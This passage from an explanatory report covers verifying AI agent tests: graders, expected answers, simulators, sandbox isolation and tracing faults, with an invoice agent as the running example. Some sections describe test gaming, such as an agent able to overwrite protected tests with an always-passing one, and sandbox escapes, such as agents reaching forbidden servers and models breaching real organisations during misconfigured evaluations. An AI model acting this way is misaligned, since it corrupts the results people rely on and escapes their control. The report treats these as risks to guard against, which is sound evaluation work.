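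One fault can also hide others in known-answer tests. While the invoice agent compares each invoice with itself, it misses all 20 planted mismatches, and nobody can tell whether it also divides by the wrong total or misreads poor scans. The designers have to fix the comparison and rerun the cases before they can see any other faults.

### Manufactured solutions in scientific software

Developers of scientific software faced this problem long before agents existed, because a faulty simulation can still produce plausible numbers. The blood-flow researchers in the first section addressed it with the method of manufactured solutions, in which the developer chooses a solution first and then constructs a problem that it solves.

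Dudson, Madsen and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, applied it to a plasma simulation program. The program solves equations of the form

∂*f*/∂*t* = *F*(*f*)

where *f* might be a density or a temperature and *F* contains the physics. The developers choose a function *f*ₘ that is easy to calculate exactly. It will not normally satisfy the equation, so they work out algebraically how far it misses:

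*S* = ∂*f*ₘ/∂*t* − *F*(*f*ₘ)

They then give the program the altered equation ∂*f*/∂*t* = *F*(*f*) + *S*, which *f*ₘ satisfies exactly.

One of their simpler tests uses the equation for diffusion along a line, ∂*f*/∂*t* = ∂²*f*/∂*x*² + *S*. They chose the solution *f* = 0.9 + 0.9*x* + 0.2 sin(5*x*²). Because this solution does not change over time, the source term *S* must equal the negative of its second derivative, which is 20*x*² sin(5*x*²) − 2 cos(5*x*²).

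The developers then check how fast the program's error, its distance from *f*ₘ, shrinks as the grid gets finer. A correct program's error is roughly *C* × *h*ᵖ, where *h* is the spacing between grid points, *C* is a constant, and the numerical method determines *p*. When *p* is 2, halving the spacing should divide the error by four. In the diffusion test, going from 64 to 128 grid points reduced the typical error from 0.000215 to 0.000052, a factor of 4.1.

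In one of the program's four basic time-stepping methods, the error should have shrunk at a third-order rate (*p* = 3), but the measured rate was 2.13. Dudson and colleagues think the likely cause is a cruder method that the program uses for the first few steps. The results still approached the right answer, though more slowly than expected, and an ordinary user would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

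Averaging errors can also hide a fault. Freno, Carnes and Weirs (2020), in *Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting Flows in Thermochemical Nonequilibrium*, tested a program for simulating very fast flight through the atmosphere. In a one-dimensional test, the average error shrank at the expected second-order rate, but the largest error on the grid shrank only at a first-order rate because the code was less accurate at the two ends, where air enters and leaves. Likewise, an invoice agent that fails every foreign-currency case but passes the rest will score 97% if those cases make up 3% of the test.

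Freno and colleagues also found that the method missed mistakes in the chemistry part of their equations, which is a formula without derivatives. The program used the same code for this formula when simulating the flow and when calculating *S*, so any mistake appeared on both sides of the comparison and cancelled out. In effect, the test compared the chemistry code with itself, much as the faulty agent compares each invoice with itself.

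To get an independent answer, they wrote a second program from the original scientific references and compared the two at up to 131,072 combinations of density and temperature. The rate of energy exchange differed by more than 1% in 29% of the samples, mainly because a lookup table contained wrong constants, which affected every sample. They also found that an iterative calculation stopped too early at low temperatures. This fault affected only a few samples, and comparisons of the vibrational energies it distorted did not reveal it when they used 32 or fewer samples. After they corrected both faults and repeated a simulation of flow over a double cone, the heat flux on its surface changed by up to 2.7%, an error that is hard to notice when nobody knows the correct result in advance.

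The method can find any coding mistake that changes the rate at which the error shrinks, according to *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories. It can miss mistakes that leave the rate unchanged. Designers of agent tests are in a weaker position. They can compare the agent's decisions with the expected ones, but no theory gives them a rate to check, like the fourfold drop in error expected from a finer grid.

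### Simulation-based calibration

Bayesian programs report a range of plausible values instead of a single answer. The program combines the statistician's prior, a distribution that expresses what is believed about an unknown quantity, with data to produce an updated distribution, the posterior. With real data, nobody knows the true value, so a program that always makes its posteriors too narrow will just look precise, and comparing one analysis with another will not reveal the fault.

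Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, proposed a test that uses invented true values. A small version would run as follows:

1. Draw a true value at random from the prior.
2. Simulate data from that value.
3. Run the program on the simulated data and draw nine values from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the nine are below the true value. This count is the rank, from 0 to 9.
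5. Repeat the procedure 200 times, with a new true value each time.

If the program is correct, the true value and the nine draws follow the same distribution, so the ten ranks are equally likely and each should occur about 20 times. If it is not, the shape of a chart of the ranks gives the developer some idea of what has gone wrong. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value falls outside the range of the nine draws too often, and the chart is U-shaped, with peaks at 0 and 9. If they are too wide, the chart has a hump in the middle. If the draws are consistently too low, high ranks become more common.

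Checking a program against a single true value does not reliably expose errors. In an example adapted from Talts and colleagues, the prior for an unknown quantity has mean 0 and variance 1, and each measurement adds noise with variance 1. The true value is 0, but an unlucky measurement gives 3. The correct posterior then has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.71, which puts the true value more than two standard deviations away, so a correct program appears to have failed. A faulty program that uses 10 for both variances gives the same mean with a standard deviation of 2.24, and appears to have succeeded. An agent that behaves differently from run to run presents a similar problem, since one run on one case can make a sound agent look faulty or a faulty one look sound.

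Talts and colleagues claim only that their test checks the computation. A program can pass even if its statistical model describes the world poorly, so the test verifies the program but does not validate the model. *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025) applies the test to methods for carrying uncertainty from the first stage of a spatial analysis into the second.

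### Correct answers that arrive late or not at all

Live work eventually produces some correct answers through disputes, audits and staff checks. In an accounts department, these answers usually come late or for a non-random sample of invoices. Otherwise, there would be much less reason to plant errors.

If the agent wrongly holds an invoice, the supplier will complain within weeks, but the company may not discover an overpayment until the annual audit. By then, an agent that handles 1,000 invoices a month may have processed 12,000 with the same fault.

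The answers that do arrive are also a biased selection. Staff have to examine held invoices to settle them, but nobody has to look again at approved ones. If a reasonably good agent holds 25 invoices in a month, five of them wrongly, staff will record five errors. The agent with the wiring fault holds none, so staff record no errors for it, and on this measure it looks better than the good agent. The bias is worse because few suppliers report being overpaid.

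Live telemetry can also miss errors in rare situations. If one invoice in 5,000 combines two currencies and the agent always gets these wrong, the first 1,000 live invoices have only an 18% chance of including one. The company would need about 15,000 invoices, or 15 months of work, for a 95% chance. A designer who thinks of the situation can write a test case for it in an hour. Even when rare cases have occurred, an average can hide them. Boston and colleagues give the example of a system with a mean accuracy of 87% that is reliable on routine work but unpredictable on the complex cases that carry the most risk.

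### When a developer's tests miss the fault

Known-answer tests do not catch every implementation error, even at a company that runs many of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made its Claude models' answers worse for some users in August and early September 2025. The company's evaluations, engineers' spot checks and initial releases to small groups did not reveal the problem. It began investigating in late August because users kept complaining.

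One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. From 5 August, it affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, during this period had at least one misrouted message.

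A second bug, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was a compiler fault that sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word. A workaround that engineers had installed in December 2024, for what seemed a different problem, had been hiding this fault. They removed the workaround in late August because they believed they had fixed the root cause, and the fault then began to affect users.

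Anthropic says its evaluations missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer may still be right, and partly because the evaluations were too noisy. A rough calculation shows how noise could hide the routing bug. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, the model normally gets 80% right, and the bug halves its success on affected requests. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the score falls by about 0.3 percentage points, well within the standard error of 1.8 points. If 16% are affected, the score falls by 6.4 points, which people would probably notice, but only if the benchmark questions passed through the same faulty routing as users' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

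These bugs created contrasts between servers and between types of hardware, but nobody knew which comparison to make. The episode is therefore consistent with the missing-contrast argument. It refutes the stronger claim that known-answer tests will find implementation errors in general, because a test can only find faults on the path its cases take through the system, and only when the effect is larger than the noise.

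Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes similar difficulties. It traces user complaints to three changes whose harm neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product had at first revealed. One change, released on 26 March, was meant to save time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software should have deleted the model's older reasoning once, but it did so at every turn for the rest of the session, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. An unrelated display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions, which made it harder to reproduce.

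In a simple known-answer case for this bug, a tester would leave a session idle for just over an hour, send three messages, and check at the third whether the reasoning from the first was still there. The intended behaviour was clear, but apparently no test covered this situation.

On 16 April, Anthropic also added an instruction telling the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and to keep most final answers under about 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. That evaluation had existed before the release, but the company had not included it in its pre-release tests.

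### What only live work reveals

Some faults do not occur until a system is in use. At the end of the month, for example, the number of invoices may triple and the order lookup tool may start to time out. An agent that receives no order might then escalate everything or, worse, guess. A test with 20 invoices puts no strain on the lookup tool. Anthropic's routing bug also depended on live conditions, since the share of affected requests rose about twentyfold after the load balancing change.

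Timing can cause errors that don't appear when designers run their test cases one at a time. Suppose a supplier accidentally sends the same invoice twice within a second. The agent checks the second copy before the payment system has recorded the payment for the first, finds no earlier payment, and approves both.

Live work also brings documents that nobody expected. A supplier might send a credit note, which has a negative total because the supplier owes the company money. That total is not more than 1% above the order, so the agent approves the credit note as an invoice. Once the designers have seen a credit note, they can easily add a case for it, as they can for double submissions and slow lookups.

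Tests with known answers can miss a wrong specification, because the expected answers come from the specification itself. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Its internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits on most tasks, and the software did what the team intended. Users said they preferred better answers to shorter waits, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

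For the invoice agent, the equivalent is the supplier in the first section who adds 0.9% to every bill. No test derived from the 1% rule can reveal this, but the live records would show a cluster of invoices just under the limit. With 200 such invoices a month on orders of $10,000 each, the company would overpay by about $18,000 a month.

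## Checking the expected answers, the graders and the isolation of the test

Suppose a test reports that the agent failed the case with the $512.00 invoice. The agent may have made a mistake, or the fault could be in the expected answer, the grader, the task or the simulated company systems. A team that always blames the agent will sometimes change behaviour that was right. Faults in the test setup can also produce false passes, which are more dangerous because people rarely investigate a pass.

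| Possible fault | Example on the $512.00 invoice | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Expected answer | The designer used an out-of-date order price | Somebody derives the answer again without seeing the first one |
| Grader | It looks for the status "on hold", but the system writes "held" | A reference solution must pass; an idle agent and deliberately wrong solutions must fail |
| Task | The tool rejects the reason code that the grader requires | A program searches for any sequence of actions that reaches the expected outcome |
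| Simulator | The order lookup returns a different order | The team compares the simulator's replies with those of the real tool |
| Agent | It misread the price | The four checks above find nothing wrong |

### Scripts that must pass and scripts that must fail

A reference solution shows only that the grader accepts at least one correct run. The designers also need runs that should fail, to check that the grader rejects them.

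The simplest test of a grader is to run an agent that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, created the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. One was τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The grader passed any run of these tasks that left the database unchanged, so an agent that returned only empty replies scored 38%, while a working agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

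A script that acts at random is almost as easy to write. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark based on behavioural experiments, includes a program that presses random valid keys. After an early trial, its designers tightened two checks, replaced one and dropped another because random key presses passed them too easily. The program still averages 31.3 overall, partly because it always reaches the end of the experiment, so an agent that scores 35 is barely better than random. An invoice agent that chose at random between approving, holding and escalating would get about a third of its decisions right.

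Submitting deliberately wrong solutions tests the grader more precisely. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, tried this on ComtradeBench, where agents collect trade records from an unreliable simulated service. The correct records scored 0.987 out of 1, as did invented records with a consistent covering report. An empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648. The grader checked the number of records against the number the agent claimed to have submitted, but never compared the records themselves with the true ones.

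The researchers then tested two other graders. The τ-bench grader gave full marks to a recorded correct run and zero to copies with a corrupted database entry or a wrong answer. On a benchmark of function calls, the grader accepted all 400 correct calls and rejected all 1,600 wrong ones. The τ-bench grader therefore detects wrong solutions well but idle agents badly, and a team that ran only one of the two checks would misjudge it.

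ComtradeBench had a second fault, which the first had masked. Its scaffolding retried failed requests and removed duplicates for the models, so in one experiment seven models submitted identical data. All seven still tied when Zhang and colleagues replaced only the grader. Differences appeared only when the models also had to decide how to handle retries and duplicates. A company testing its whole invoice system can reasonably leave this work to the scaffolding, but the scores are then a poor basis for deciding which model is best.

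For the $512.00 invoice, the designers could write four wrong solutions:

- approve the invoice;
- hold it with the reason "quantity mismatch";
- hold it correctly, but also change the supplier's bank details;
- announce that the invoice is on hold without touching it.

If the grader passes any of these, the designers know which condition is missing.

### Deriving the answers a second time

None of these scripts can check whether the expected answer is right. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine public benchmarks in which a system applies written rules to cases, a task close to the invoice agent's. In one tax case, the form requires subtracting one line from another and entering zero if the result is zero or less. Here 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090, so the entry should be zero. The program that generated the expected answers left out the zero rule and carried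 −1,090 forward, which turned a tax bill of $703 into a refund of $387.

Restoring the instruction changed 27 of the 300 expected answers. The researchers rescored the recorded responses of three models, and each model gained 15 to 25 accepted answers. The gap between two of them, Haiku 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, shrank from 14 answers to four.

Xiao and Cai found an error in OpenExempt, a benchmark about which assets a bankrupt person can keep. The benchmark gives models the maximum that each legal exemption can protect, but in 33 of 100 records its own final answer exceeds one of those maximums. Running the original program again would not have helped, because it reproduces the conflict exactly.

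Two errors can also cancel out. In another tax benchmark, a reference program counted a taxpayer's dependent father twice and omitted her own exemption. Each exemption was worth $2,000, so the total of $4,000 was correct. A case with a different number of dependants would probably have exposed the errors. This is a good reason to derive answers for several variants of a case and to check the intermediate figures.

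In an independent derivation, someone who hasn't seen the first answer derives the answer again from the rule and the facts. If the two answers differ, the designers can ask whoever owns the policy. This second derivation takes little work for arithmetic like the invoice agent's, but much more when the answer is a large table of data.

*ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work checking expected answers can involve. It re-examined a benchmark in which agents load data into a warehouse and transform it into new tables. In 81 tasks, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced tables whose columns did not all match the expected ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, studied all 660 mismatched columns and looked for a database query that would reproduce each expected answer. It found one for 630 columns. For the other 30, no reasonable reading of the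 task gave the expected values. A data engineer reviewed every diagnosis.

The audit found at least one benchmark error in 82.7% of the failed tasks, although these errors explained only 33% of the mismatched columns. The researchers relaxed comparisons that were too strict, such as those that treated different ways of writing true and false as mismatches, and removed the 30 columns. The same agent's score then rose from 22.66% to 32.51%. They left ambiguous column descriptions unchanged because they think an agent should be able to handle them.

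This method is weaker than deriving the answers independently. The auditing model had access to the expected answer and searched for a query that produced it, and such a search may find a justification for a wrong answer. The audit also covered only columns that the agent had failed, so it would have missed any wrong expected answer that the agent had matched by making the same mistake. The correction was therefore likely to raise the score.

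Xiao and Cai give a sensible rule for when to run the agent again after a correction. The team can rescore the recorded runs if only the expected answer or the grader has changed, but it needs new runs if the agent would now see different information.

### Tasks that no agent could complete

Some tasks are impossible because the agent's tools cannot produce the expected outcome. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes AIProbe, a program that looks for such tasks. It generates varied environments and goals, then searches for a safe sequence of actions from start to goal. The search uses the same actions as the agent, but it determines their effects by trying them in a simulator instead of relying on the agent's model of the world.

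When an agent fails, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent if the search finds a safe plan, and to the environment if it doesn't. In one example, an agent must cross a grid that contains lava. The environment is at fault if lava blocks every route to the goal, but the agent is at fault if it walks into the lava when a safe path exists. The search has a depth limit, so it can miss a long solution and wrongly attribute the failure to the environment. The method's published examples also involve agents moving through simulated worlds, which is quite different from paperwork.

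Still, the idea suits the invoice agent because the agent has few possible actions. Suppose it has 20 possible tool calls, counting each reason code as a separate call. There are 20³ = 8,000 sequences of three calls, and a computer can try them all against the simulated company systems. If none reaches the expected outcome, the case needs repair.

A task can also be impossible because the agent cannot know the answer. If the order is missing from the simulated records, the search may still reach "held, price mismatch" by trying every reason code, but a sound agent has no way to tell that the price is wrong. Xiao and Cai found a legal question whose answer depended on a table of tax rates missing from the supplied extract. In PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark for spotting breaches of policy, they found 279 groups of records with identical inputs but conflicting answers, and no system can get every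 record in such a group right. A program can find these duplicates. To find missing facts, the designers can show a colleague exactly what the agent sees and ask whether the answer follows from it.

Tasks can stop working when the websites they depend on change. Zhu and colleagues found that this had happened to 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software. The broken tasks lowered one agent's measured success on that part of the benchmark by 28 percentage points. Testing on frozen copies of documents and systems avoids the problem.

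### Simulated tools that give wrong replies

An agent that receives the wrong order from a simulated lookup tool will probably make the wrong decision, which will look like the agent's error in the record. The risk is greater when a language model imitates the tool. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) built a large collection of tools simulated this way, mainly for training agents. To measure the simulator's accuracy, they had it imitate 20 tools from another benchmark that run on ordinary code, and compared the replies to 161 calls. The replies matched on 151 calls (94%).

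That is impressive for a simulator with no tool-specific code, but a test case usually needs several calls. If errors were spread randomly across calls, a case with ten calls would have only a 54% chance of having none (0.94¹⁰). All ten errors came from six of the 20 tools, however, so cases that avoided those six would have been unaffected. Castellani and colleagues attribute most of the mismatches to the order in which a tool runs its checks, such as whether it verifies the user's login before or after examining the request. Such mismatches hardly matter for training, but they might in a test, because an agent could reasonably escalate after "not authorised" but try again after "invalid amount".

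Programmed simulators don't make random errors, but they can make the same error every time, like the one in the audit-document experiment that counted hidden files. To check either kind of simulator, the team can send the same calls to it and to a test copy of the real tool, then compare the replies. The calls should include some that ought to fail, such as a request for an order that doesn't exist.

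### Three ways of grading

A grader can check the final state of the records, check the sequence of actions, or use a model to judge the whole run, and each method produces different errors.

| Method | What it may wrongly accept | What it may wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|
| End state | A correct hold by an agent that never opened the order | An acceptable result that the designers did not list |
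| Sequence of actions | The right steps with the wrong amount or reason | A legitimate route that the designers did not foresee |
| Judging model | A persuasive account of work that the agent did badly or not at all | Correct work in an unfamiliar form |

The best evidence on wrong rejections comes from *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026). It examines 150 recorded runs from five benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop software. The benchmarks had scored all 150 as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, then two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on.

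The reviewers concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 22%. In 16 of those runs the grader had rejected a task the agent had completed, and in the other seven the task was broken. WebArena's graders, which match answers, addresses and page content, wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs. OSWorld's, which inspect the final state of the machine, wrongly rejected 8 of 57. WorkArena's grader checks records and fields in a business system, as an invoice test would, and the reviewers found no wrong verdicts in its 24 runs. That is encouraging, but a grader that is wrong 10% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of making no errors in 24 runs.

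Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so their study doesn't measure how often graders pass bad work. This does happen, even when graders check the final state. In WorkArena++, a related benchmark, one task requires a gap of at most one hour between scheduled requests, but the grader allows 24 hours. When Xiao and Cai gave it a schedule with a two-hour gap, it passed.

Graders that check text can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. A grader in LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, deleted the decimal point from each answer before reading the number, so $259,487.13 became 25,948,713. Fixing this and a separate fault, which made it reject every answer of zero, raised the number of accepted answers for each of three models from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, on the same responses. In TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, the agent has to tell managers what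 their equipment will cost and whether the budget is sufficient. The grader checked only for the totals, so it gave full marks to replies that stated the wrong conclusion about the budget.

Grading by sequence can be less rigid than the table suggests. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) describes a validator that learns the required steps from a few successful runs. It merges the runs into a graph and keeps only the states that every route to the end must pass through. A loading screen that appears in only some runs is therefore optional. A new run passes if it contains the required states in the right order and ends in the correct state.

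The researchers tested the validator on an agent that operates the programming editor VS Code, and simulated a product bug by leaving an extension uninstalled. Given three successful runs as examples, the validator correctly classified all 25 test runs as passes or failures. The agent's own judgments of whether it had succeeded had a reported accuracy of 82.2%. The comparison supports checking an agent's claims independently, but the evidence is thin because it rests on one bug. Also, 82.2% isn't a whole number of runs out of 25, so the two figures may not describe the same runs. The validator was much worse at explaining failures. It correctly attributed 8 of 11 failures caused by the product bug and only one of three caused by agent errors.

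A validator of this kind also accepts any fault that all its examples share. If the invoice agent compares each invoice with itself, three apparently successful runs will show it opening the invoice, looking up the order and approving, and the validator would learn to treat those steps as success.

Judging models can assess things that a program cannot, but they should not always be able to overrule a program's tests. In *EverydayBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 scores each piece of work against a list of weighted criteria. It takes direct tests into account but can pass a task despite an adverse result. This is reasonable for a long report with one dead link, but not for a payment. For the invoice agent, a wrong status or amount should fail the run outright, and the judging model can assess whether the message to the buyer is clear. Even then, the team should compare its verdicts with people's, because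 judging models can miss obvious failures. WebArena's judge, for instance, accepted empty replies when the expected answer was "N/A".

Errors can also arise after grading, when the scores are averaged. The official scoring program of ConditionalQA, a benchmark of questions about policy documents, leaves a question out of the average if the system submits no answer. When Xiao and Cai counted missing answers as zero, one model's score fell from 58.0% to 47.2%. An invoice agent that crashed on ten of 100 cases and decided the other 90 correctly would score 100% under such a program.

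### How common faulty tests are

Zhu and colleagues found faulty tasks in seven of the ten benchmarks they examined, faulty grading in seven, and shortcomings in how all ten reported results. The benchmarks were popular and many were in use at leading AI companies, so these faults had persisted despite a good deal of attention.

Manual audits are slow, and two groups have tried to automate them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment, and prompts it to find contradictions among them. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had already helped review, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators later confirmed. One instruction named a different data file from the one the reference solution read. Another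 asked for chemical structures in a standard notation, but the grader searched for drug names.

BenchGuard also did well on a harder test. Experts had separately corrected 24 problems in a set of 50 bioinformatics tasks, and five models together found 20 of them. The whole audit cost less than $15, so a company could audit its invoice cases every time it changes them, though somebody would still have to decide which findings are real.

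*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing agent that examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was 13.2% for mathematics, 20.6% for tasks involving agents and tools, and 42.2% for safety. Nobody has checked most of these findings by hand.

The best test of the method's accuracy comes from Terminal-Bench 2, whose maintainers had independently proposed fixes for 21 problems of the kind the auditors were looking for. The agent, which in this case could also read recorded runs, found 14 of them. Only 58% of its findings closely matched one of the fixes, but that understates its accuracy because the maintainers had not found every problem. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 findings on tasks outside the maintainers' list and judged eight fully correct.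 Even so, 25.7% is better read as the share of tasks that deserve a second look than as the share that are broken.

A company's own invoice tests are simpler than most of these benchmarks, but fewer people look at them, so they would benefit from the kind of review used in *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of healthcare tasks. *HealthAgentBench* tries several agents on every new task and reads the transcripts before accepting it. If an agent has found an unintended shortcut, or if several answers seem defensible, the task goes back for redesign.

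### Isolating the test before the first run

The agent must not be able to reach the answers. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list and overwrite the archive's contents without the password. The agent could replace the tests with one that always succeeds and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gives the agent under test no access to the held-out data. A second agent calculates the score with a standard program, and a third inspects the run for attempts to game the evaluation. In the invoice test, the expected outcomes should be stored on a machine that the agent's tools cannot reach, and a script should confirm this by trying to open them through those tools.

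The agent must not be able to reach the outside world either. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Testers should therefore check the isolation, as they do the grader, before any agent runs.

The team can start with credentials. It should search the configuration files, tool settings and saved logins in the test environment for passwords and keys. Only keys made for the test should be there, and the team should confirm that the real payment service refuses them.

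The team can then test the network isolation by running a plain script, with no language model, inside the sandbox. The script tries to contact a server that the team owns outside the sandbox, by web request, name lookup and email. Every attempt should fail. The team should first check that the same attempts reach the server from an ordinary computer, because a broken server would also receive nothing. If the agent's model runs at an outside provider, the sandbox needs a single exception for that service. *HealthAgentBench*, for example, limits its agents' network access to the providers' model interfaces.

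Finally, the team should check that simulated actions don't affect real systems. One of the deliberately wrong solutions is a script that approves the $512.00 invoice. The team gives this invoice a reference number that exists nowhere else and runs the script. The payment should appear in the simulated ledger, and a search for the number in the real payment system, the outgoing mail and the supplier records should find nothing.

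A script tries only the routes that its author thought of. In CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, one task was to trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents passed suspiciously often, and found that the agents could contact the server directly because it was on the same internal network. Blocking that route lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points. It is safer to block all connections by default and permit only those that the test needs. New tools and renewed keys can also invalidate earlier checks, so the test software should repeat the checks before every batch of runs and not start the agent if any check fails.

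## Finding the cause of a failure, correcting the agent and deciding that it passes

If the expected answer, the grader, the task and the simulated systems are all sound, a failed case is evidence that the agent is at fault, but the wrong result alone does not identify the cause. An agent that approves the $512.00 invoice may have opened the wrong order, misread a total, miscalculated the excess or ignored a correct calculation, and each needs a different fix.

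### Giving each stage a correct input

The invoice agent has four stages, which retrieve the invoice and the order, extract the totals, compare them and make a decision. The designers know what each stage should produce for the case, so they can test each one separately by giving it the correct output of the stage before. The first stage that produces a wrong output is faulty, since its input was correct.

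The table applies this to an earlier example, in which a programmer connected the invoice total to both inputs of the comparison.

| Stage | Correct input supplied | Correct output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | The invoice number | The invoice and its order | The invoice and its order |
| Field extraction | Both documents | Totals of 512.00 and 500.00 | 512.00 and 500.00 |
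| Comparison | 512.00 and 500.00 | 2.4% over | 0.00% over |
| Decision | 2.4% over | Hold, "price mismatch" | Hold, "price mismatch" |

The comparison is the first stage to fail. The decision stage is sound, and it approved the invoice in the original run only because it received 0.00%. Testing the decision stage separately also checks for a second fault that the first might be hiding.

The tester should put the correct totals where the extraction stage normally leaves its results and let the agent's own code pass them to the comparison tool. The programmer's mistake may be in that code rather than in the tool. If it is, a tester who calls the tool directly with 512.00 and 500.00 gets the right answer, and all four stages pass although the agent still approves the invoice.

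An output can also be correct by one standard and useless to the next stage. *Show Me the Answer* (2026) examines a system that finds an item on a business dashboard by cropping the image to the right chart and then searching the crop. The first stage met its accuracy standard in 376 cases, but the system failed in 150 of them. In 135, the second stage failed even with a perfect crop. In the other 15, the crop apparently left out the target. An invoice agent has the same problem if its extraction stage returns "512,00", which a person would accept but the comparison tool might read as 51,200.

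Later stages can also hide an early fault. *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,500 runs of five systems that answer questions from documents they look up. At least one stage was faulty in 37% of the runs, and more than a third of those runs still gave a correct answer. For example, if the lookup misses the passage that defines GDPR, the language model can still define it from its training, but it could not do the same for a company's own leave policy. Among the 357 runs with wrong answers, 71% had a faulty stage before the one that wrote the answer.

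Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of recovery in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. They inserted a wrong intermediate result into the first of four stages that solve arithmetic problems. When the later stages saw only their predecessor's output, the model Qwen3-14B kept 37% of the accuracy it had without the fault. When they could also see the original problem, it kept 69%. An invoice agent whose decision stage can read both documents may likewise notice the $12 difference and hold the invoice despite the 0.00%. But the comparison would still be broken, so the team should check intermediate values on passed cases too.

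Substitution can also help the team decide what to repair first. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues used it in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) on a system that wrote captions for photographs. One component listed the objects in the picture, another wrote candidate captions, and a third chose among them. Paid workers corrected each component's output by hand, and the researchers reran the rest of the system. Correcting the object list produced a gain of 18%, correcting the candidate captions 3%, and correcting the final choice 27%. The system's designers had expected the component that listed objects to matter most.

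Some corrections made captions worse. In one example, the object detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. With the computer removed from the list, the captioning component assigned too low a probability to a bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. When components have been adjusted to compensate for each other's faults, fixing one fault can cause other components to fail, so even a correct repair to one component requires a test of the whole system.

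### When the agent chooses its own steps

Many agents have no fixed stages. The model may look up the order, reopen the invoice and search by supplier, in a different sequence each time. The team can still apply the method to the individual steps of a recorded run.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the "decisive error", the earliest action that, if corrected, turns the failure into a success. A language model given the right answer proposes a small correction to the first step, and the system reruns everything after it. If the run still fails, the model restores the original step and tries correcting the next one. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for a step and counts the step as responsible if at least one leads to success.

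The word "earliest" matters because correcting a later step can also produce the right result. If the invoice agent opened last year's order at step 3 and approved the invoice at step 6, replacing "approve" with "hold" would correct the result, even though step 6 followed sensibly from what the agent had read. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, argues that an agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out.

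A rerun can also succeed by luck. Shah therefore has the same model choose again at a given step, without correcting its choice, and runs the remaining steps many times to see how much the failure rate changes. An irrelevant early step can seem to matter, because a new choice there leads to new choices at every later step. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which choosing again makes a statistically clear difference to the failure rate. The method found the right step in small artificial examples with planted causes, but that is limited evidence that it works on long runs with real tools.

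A failure sometimes has no single cause. If the agent misreads a total and also skips a check that would have caught the mistake, fixing either step would prevent the failure. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 failed runs from a standard benchmark and judged the official label of the faulty step uncertain in 14. In many of these, the agents had tried several plans and made a different mistake in each. *DoVer* treats a suspected cause as a hypothesis and tests it by changing the instruction at that point and rerunning. Depending on the tasks, this confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the hypotheses and left the rest undecided.

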